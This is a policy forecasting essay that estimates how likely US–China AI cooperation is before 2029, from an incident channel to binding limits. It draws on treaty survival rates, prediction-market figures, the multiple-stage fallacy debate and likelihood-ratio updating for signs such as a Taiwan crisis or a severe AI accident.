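The governments have already agreed on the incident channel, so the chance of reaching agreement is 100 per cent. Its chance of staying in force ranges from 75 per cent, the rate for the six nuclear treaties if every ending counts, to 95 per cent, the rate for all thirteen earlier agreements if only withdrawals count. The values for "obeyed" come from US–China military exchanges, which had a 55 per cent chance of going five years without an interruption but were running 86 per cent of the time. These figures cover talks and tests of the line. The chance that either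 government would promptly admit an embarrassing accident is lower, given what happened in Aralsk and Wuhan.

For shared testing, Mantic's *Will the US and China Release a Joint Statement* showed a 25 per cent chance in May 2026 that the official dialogue would commit to a shared safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. This is weak evidence because almost nobody had traded on the question, and it is probably too high because committing to a benchmark is a smaller step than running a joint test. Extending it by a year at the same rate gives 37 per cent. The low value is the 9 per cent forecast for a limit, because governments ready to restrict frontier AI would be unlikely to refuse to compare tests. For survival, the military exchanges give 55 per cent and the thirteen agreements, counting every ending, give 91 per cent. The low value for "obeyed" is 33 per cent, because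 the United States was a named participant in one of the Network's three joint exercises. The high value is 85 per cent, the most favourable count of modest Washington–Moscow arrangements still working in 2020.

The low value for reaching a written pledge is 21 per cent, which is the 26 per cent forecast of a signed treaty by 2030 adjusted for a deadline one year earlier. The high value is 55 per cent. The governments have published one pledge involving AI, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in the 2.6 years since their first official AI talks, and at that pace they would have a 55 per cent chance of publishing another before 2029. A rate based on one event could easily be far off. The survival values are the same as for the channel. "Obeyed" ranges from 25 per cent, the value for uninspected pledges, to 85 per cent, the nuclear treaties' chance of still working after five years.

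| Level | Reached before 2029 | In force after five years | Obeyed | Result, low to high | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Channel | 100% | 75–95% | 55–86% | 41–82% | 58% |
| 2. Testing | 9–37% | 55–91% | 33–85% | 2–29% | 7% |
| 3. Pledge | 21–55% | 75–95% | 25–85% | 4–44% | 13% |
| 4. Limits | 5–16% | 52–91% | 25–88% | 1–13% | 3% |

The definition of a pledge affects the third row more than any of this evidence does. The estimate requires a new pledge on frontier AI, because the Lima statement covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons. A forecaster who counted the Lima statement as a pledge would put the chance of reaching one at 100 per cent, and the result would rise to between 19 and 81 per cent.

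### Which input moves the result most?

Dividing an input's high value by its low value shows how much it can change the estimate. For a binding limit, this factor is 3.5 for the chance that governments comply, 3.2 for the chance that they agree to the limit, and 1.8 for the chance that it stays in force. Compliance is also the largest source of uncertainty for pledges and for the channel. For shared testing, the largest source is whether the governments will start at all.

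The dates when past treaties ended are the best-documented evidence, but they change the forecast least for agreements that do not exist yet. Learning whether inspectors could detect a secret training run would help more. *AI 2027* argues that they could. It estimates that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. It also argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with projects run openly.

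The middle estimate for a binding limit rises from 3 to about 5 per cent if the team is right that the probability of obedience is 88 per cent, and falls to between 1 and 2 per cent if the team is wrong and the probability is 25 per cent. The claim about smuggled chips is the most doubtful, because better training methods let a small hidden cluster do more each year.

### How did earlier forecasters approach the problem?

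In 2023, Oliver Guest made a staged estimate for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, about an agreement to ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with dangerous goals. The agreement would include inspections, as well as monitoring built into chips. He thought governments would consider it only after a "risk awareness moment", the point at which concern about extreme risks makes drastic measures possible, though not inevitable. Such a moment could follow an accident, a speech or a gradual change of opinion.

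Guest assumed that such a moment had come for officials and the public in both countries, and that at least ten experienced specialists were working mainly to bring the agreement about. He then gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted, and a 70 per cent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. The chance of both is therefore about 40 per cent. By "serious" he meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first.

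Guest also estimated how long success would take by averaging negotiating times from five reference classes, ranging from 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 to 9.4 years for the inspection agreements that richer countries made with the IAEA. The weighted average was 4.5 years. Excluding the inspection agreements would lower it to 3.3 years, but they are arguably the closest match for a verified limit. Guest expected frightened governments to move a little faster and settled on about four years, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight.

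Guest's 40 per cent and the Metaculus 9 per cent are compatible, because his figure assumes that alarm has already taken hold. His estimate of how long an agreement would take is more useful now. Even if both countries reached a risk awareness moment in December 2026, an agreement before 2029 would have to come at the fast end of his range. This supports a low probability of reaching level 4 before 2029 and a higher one for later dates.

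Guest left open whether there would be time to finish an agreement before it stopped being useful. A follow-up for the Bristol AI Safety Centre later in 2023 put the chance of enough time at 40 per cent or more. It considered only policymakers, and gave a 60 per cent chance that their risk awareness moment would come by 2026. Nobody can score the 2026 forecast cleanly, because there is no agreed test for whether "drastic measures are possible". The two governments have since set up an incident channel, but Trump rejects strong regulation. The follow-up also relied on a review whose median date for economically transformative AI was 2045. A forecaster who expects such AI much sooner should lower the 40 per cent estimate.

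In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a more careful method to study a different question, whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone builds one in the United States by 2035. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts met online for three hours. They followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), in which each person gives a private estimate, sees everyone else's reasons, discusses them and revises the estimate. The organisers then average the final estimates without requiring agreement.

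The participants also saw data on 35 past American technologies. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but 23 per cent of the notable AI systems, with general-purpose, dual-use and ambitious scientific technologies in between. A statistical tool that weighted the five classes equally gave an estimate of 59 per cent. The participants ended at 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent range of 11 to 61. Eight of the eleven said the data had made them raise their forecasts, but the changes were small. Their first answers closely predicted their last ones (R² = 0.9). More discussion would probably not have removed much of the uncertainty.

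The workshop also included a consistency check that other forecasters can use. Participants estimated the overall chance that the government would lead the project and the chance of each of five ways it could do so. The five estimates should add up to the overall chance. They did so exactly for seven people and were eight points off for one. Estimates for an AI treaty can be checked in a similar way. The Metaculus forecasts imply a 62 per cent chance that both countries would be parties to a treaty in 2030 if both had signed one. That is within the range of 52 to 91 per cent for a limit staying in force, though the two estimates cover different lengths of time.

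### Does multiplying steps understate the odds?

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns that breaking an event into stages tends to make it look too unlikely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast from August 2015, which gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each of six stages to the Republican nomination, or about 2 per cent overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same method implied a 25 per cent chance, while prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

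Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. Forecasters fail to imagine how much they would learn if the early steps succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look almost impossible. Even people who know about the problem can make these mistakes. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares multiplied his own quick estimates to get a 77 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, then said the numbers were probably a bit low because of this problem.

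The first mistake could affect the estimate for a binding limit. Whatever led Washington and Beijing to agree on one, such as a shared fright or a political thaw, would also make them more likely to keep their word. If an agreement, once reached, deserved the high values for survival and obedience, the estimate would be 9% × 91% × 88%, or about 7 per cent, more than twice the middle estimate.

Yudkowsky had also criticised an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman pointed out that multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. He argued that listing the steps also counters the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan. Businesses use the method to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and he says it does much better there than a single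 guess. He conceded that it is hard to reason as if several surprising things had already happened.

Kaufman's defence works fairly well here because there are only three steps, and the survival rates come from treaties that governments had already concluded, so they are conditional on success at the first step. But those treaties limited missiles, not AI, and the objection is still a good reason to take the upper half of the range for levels 3 and 4 seriously.

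Guest's estimate depends on alarm about extreme risks, but a government could support a halt without fearing that AI will escape control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. However, adding up many such routes can make an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes, just as multiplying many steps can make it too low. The middle values for the four levels add up to 81 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds would be 67 per cent if the four were independent, and 58 per cent if the channel survived in every case where a higher level did.

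### Updating when something happens

A forecaster can revise an estimate by multiplying the old odds of the agreement by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing a sign if the agreement will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agreement won't happen.

If an agreement has a 10 per cent chance, its odds are 1 to 9. A sign that is three times as likely to appear if the agreement is coming than if it is not raises those odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 10 of 100 possible futures contain the agreement, the sign might appear in 6 of those 10 (60 per cent) and in 18 of the other 90 (20 per cent). The sign then appears in 24 futures, and 6 of them, or 25 per cent, contain the agreement.

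If the sign does not appear, the forecast should fall, because only 4 of the remaining 76 futures, or about 5 per cent, include the agreement. A forecaster who raises an estimate after good news but never lowers it when expected good news does not arrive will gradually become too optimistic. A missed November session of the US–China dialogue, for example, would be a reason to lower the estimate.

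Some signs have a ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the estimate. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump while he was publicly rejecting guardrails, so his speeches were a poor guide to whether talks were happening. Signs that share a cause should count only once. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to 50 per cent, but a summit and the statement issued at its end count as one sign.

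Forecasting sites can supply the ratios. Metaculus once asked for the chance of a US–China AI treaty, and 11 people gave 1 per cent if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5 per cent if it did not. If they thought the two outcomes equally likely, their overall forecast was 3 per cent, so a ban or sale had a ratio of about one-third. Eleven people are far too few for that number to be trusted, but the same pair of questions about a joint test or a Taiwan crisis would be very useful.

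### Signs to watch

The likelihood ratios in this table are judgements, chosen to show the direction and rough size of each change. The starting probabilities are 58 per cent for a channel still working after five years and 9 per cent for reaching a limit before 2029.

| Sign | Channel still works (from 58%) | Limit reached (from 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| A real alert through the channel | × 4, to 85% | × 1.5, to 13% |
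| A published joint test of frontier models | × 2, to 73% | × 3, to 23% |
| A severe AI accident | × 0.5 to 2, to 41–73% | × 0.5 to 4, to 5–28% |
| A Taiwan crisis | × 0.4, to 36% | × 0.3, to 3% |
| A new US president in January 2029 | × 0.8 to 1.25, to 52–63% | Comes after the deadline |
| A sudden lead for one side | × 0.8, to 52% | × 0.4, to 4% |

An alert would be strong evidence because it would show that someone staffs the channel and that a government is willing to admit a problem. A warning about an accident at home would be stronger evidence than one about a terrorist group, because the sender has more to lose by disclosing it. Just before the September summit, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described a proposal to cover AI incidents that threaten national security. If the governments keep that high threshold, several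 years without an alert would be weak evidence about whether the channel works.

A joint test would raise the odds of a limit more than an alert would, because inspectors checking compliance would need many of the skills used in testing. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments plan to exchange testing practices, but an exchange would be a much weaker sign than a joint test, since each side can choose what to reveal.

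A severe accident could strengthen or weaken cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow within a year, and governments adopted a convention on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. In both cases the danger was obvious, and each government could see that it might be the next victim. COVID-19 worsened relations between Washington and Beijing, because each blamed the other and China had reason to withhold evidence. An AI accident that hurt both countries and had a clear technical cause would probably strengthen cooperation. One that began in a Chinese laboratory and damaged American hospitals, or the reverse, could end the talks and persuade the victim that it needed stronger AI for its own defence.

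Even an enormous disaster might not produce a good agreement. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78 per cent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. "Insufficient" is vague, and an insufficient response could still include a treaty. Forecasters would learn more from the first days after an accident than from its death toll, in particular from whether the responsible government used the incident channel before the news became public.

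A Taiwan crisis should lower the estimate at every level, by an amount that depends on its severity. After the US House Speaker visited Taiwan in 2022, China broke off military talks but later returned to them. After a similar suspension, a forecaster should sharply lower the odds of an unbroken record, but should lower the odds that the channel is running in 2031 much less. A war would justify a far lower ratio than the one in the table.

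A new president could drop the channel as a predecessor's project or keep it as an easy success. Biden and Xi made their Lima statement at what GZERO Media noted was probably their last meeting before Biden left office, so none of its American negotiators stayed to build on it. Trump's officials held their first AI talks with China only in September 2026, 20 months into his term. An agreement signed late in 2028 would face the same risk. Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop also said the 2028 election adds uncertainty.

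A sudden lead would have to be clearly larger than the present gap, which most evidence puts at four to nine months. Such a lead would give the leader less reason to accept a limit and the laggard more reason to steal, sabotage or race. The workshop's participants thought that Washington would be more likely to nationalise an AI company, or compel one to work for it, if it believed it was losing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes a warning that fear of a breakthrough could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and suggests planning instead for a transition made up of many uneven steps. If the transition happened that way, a lead would grow slowly enough for the two governments to renegotiate, and the ratio of 0.4 would be too pessimistic.
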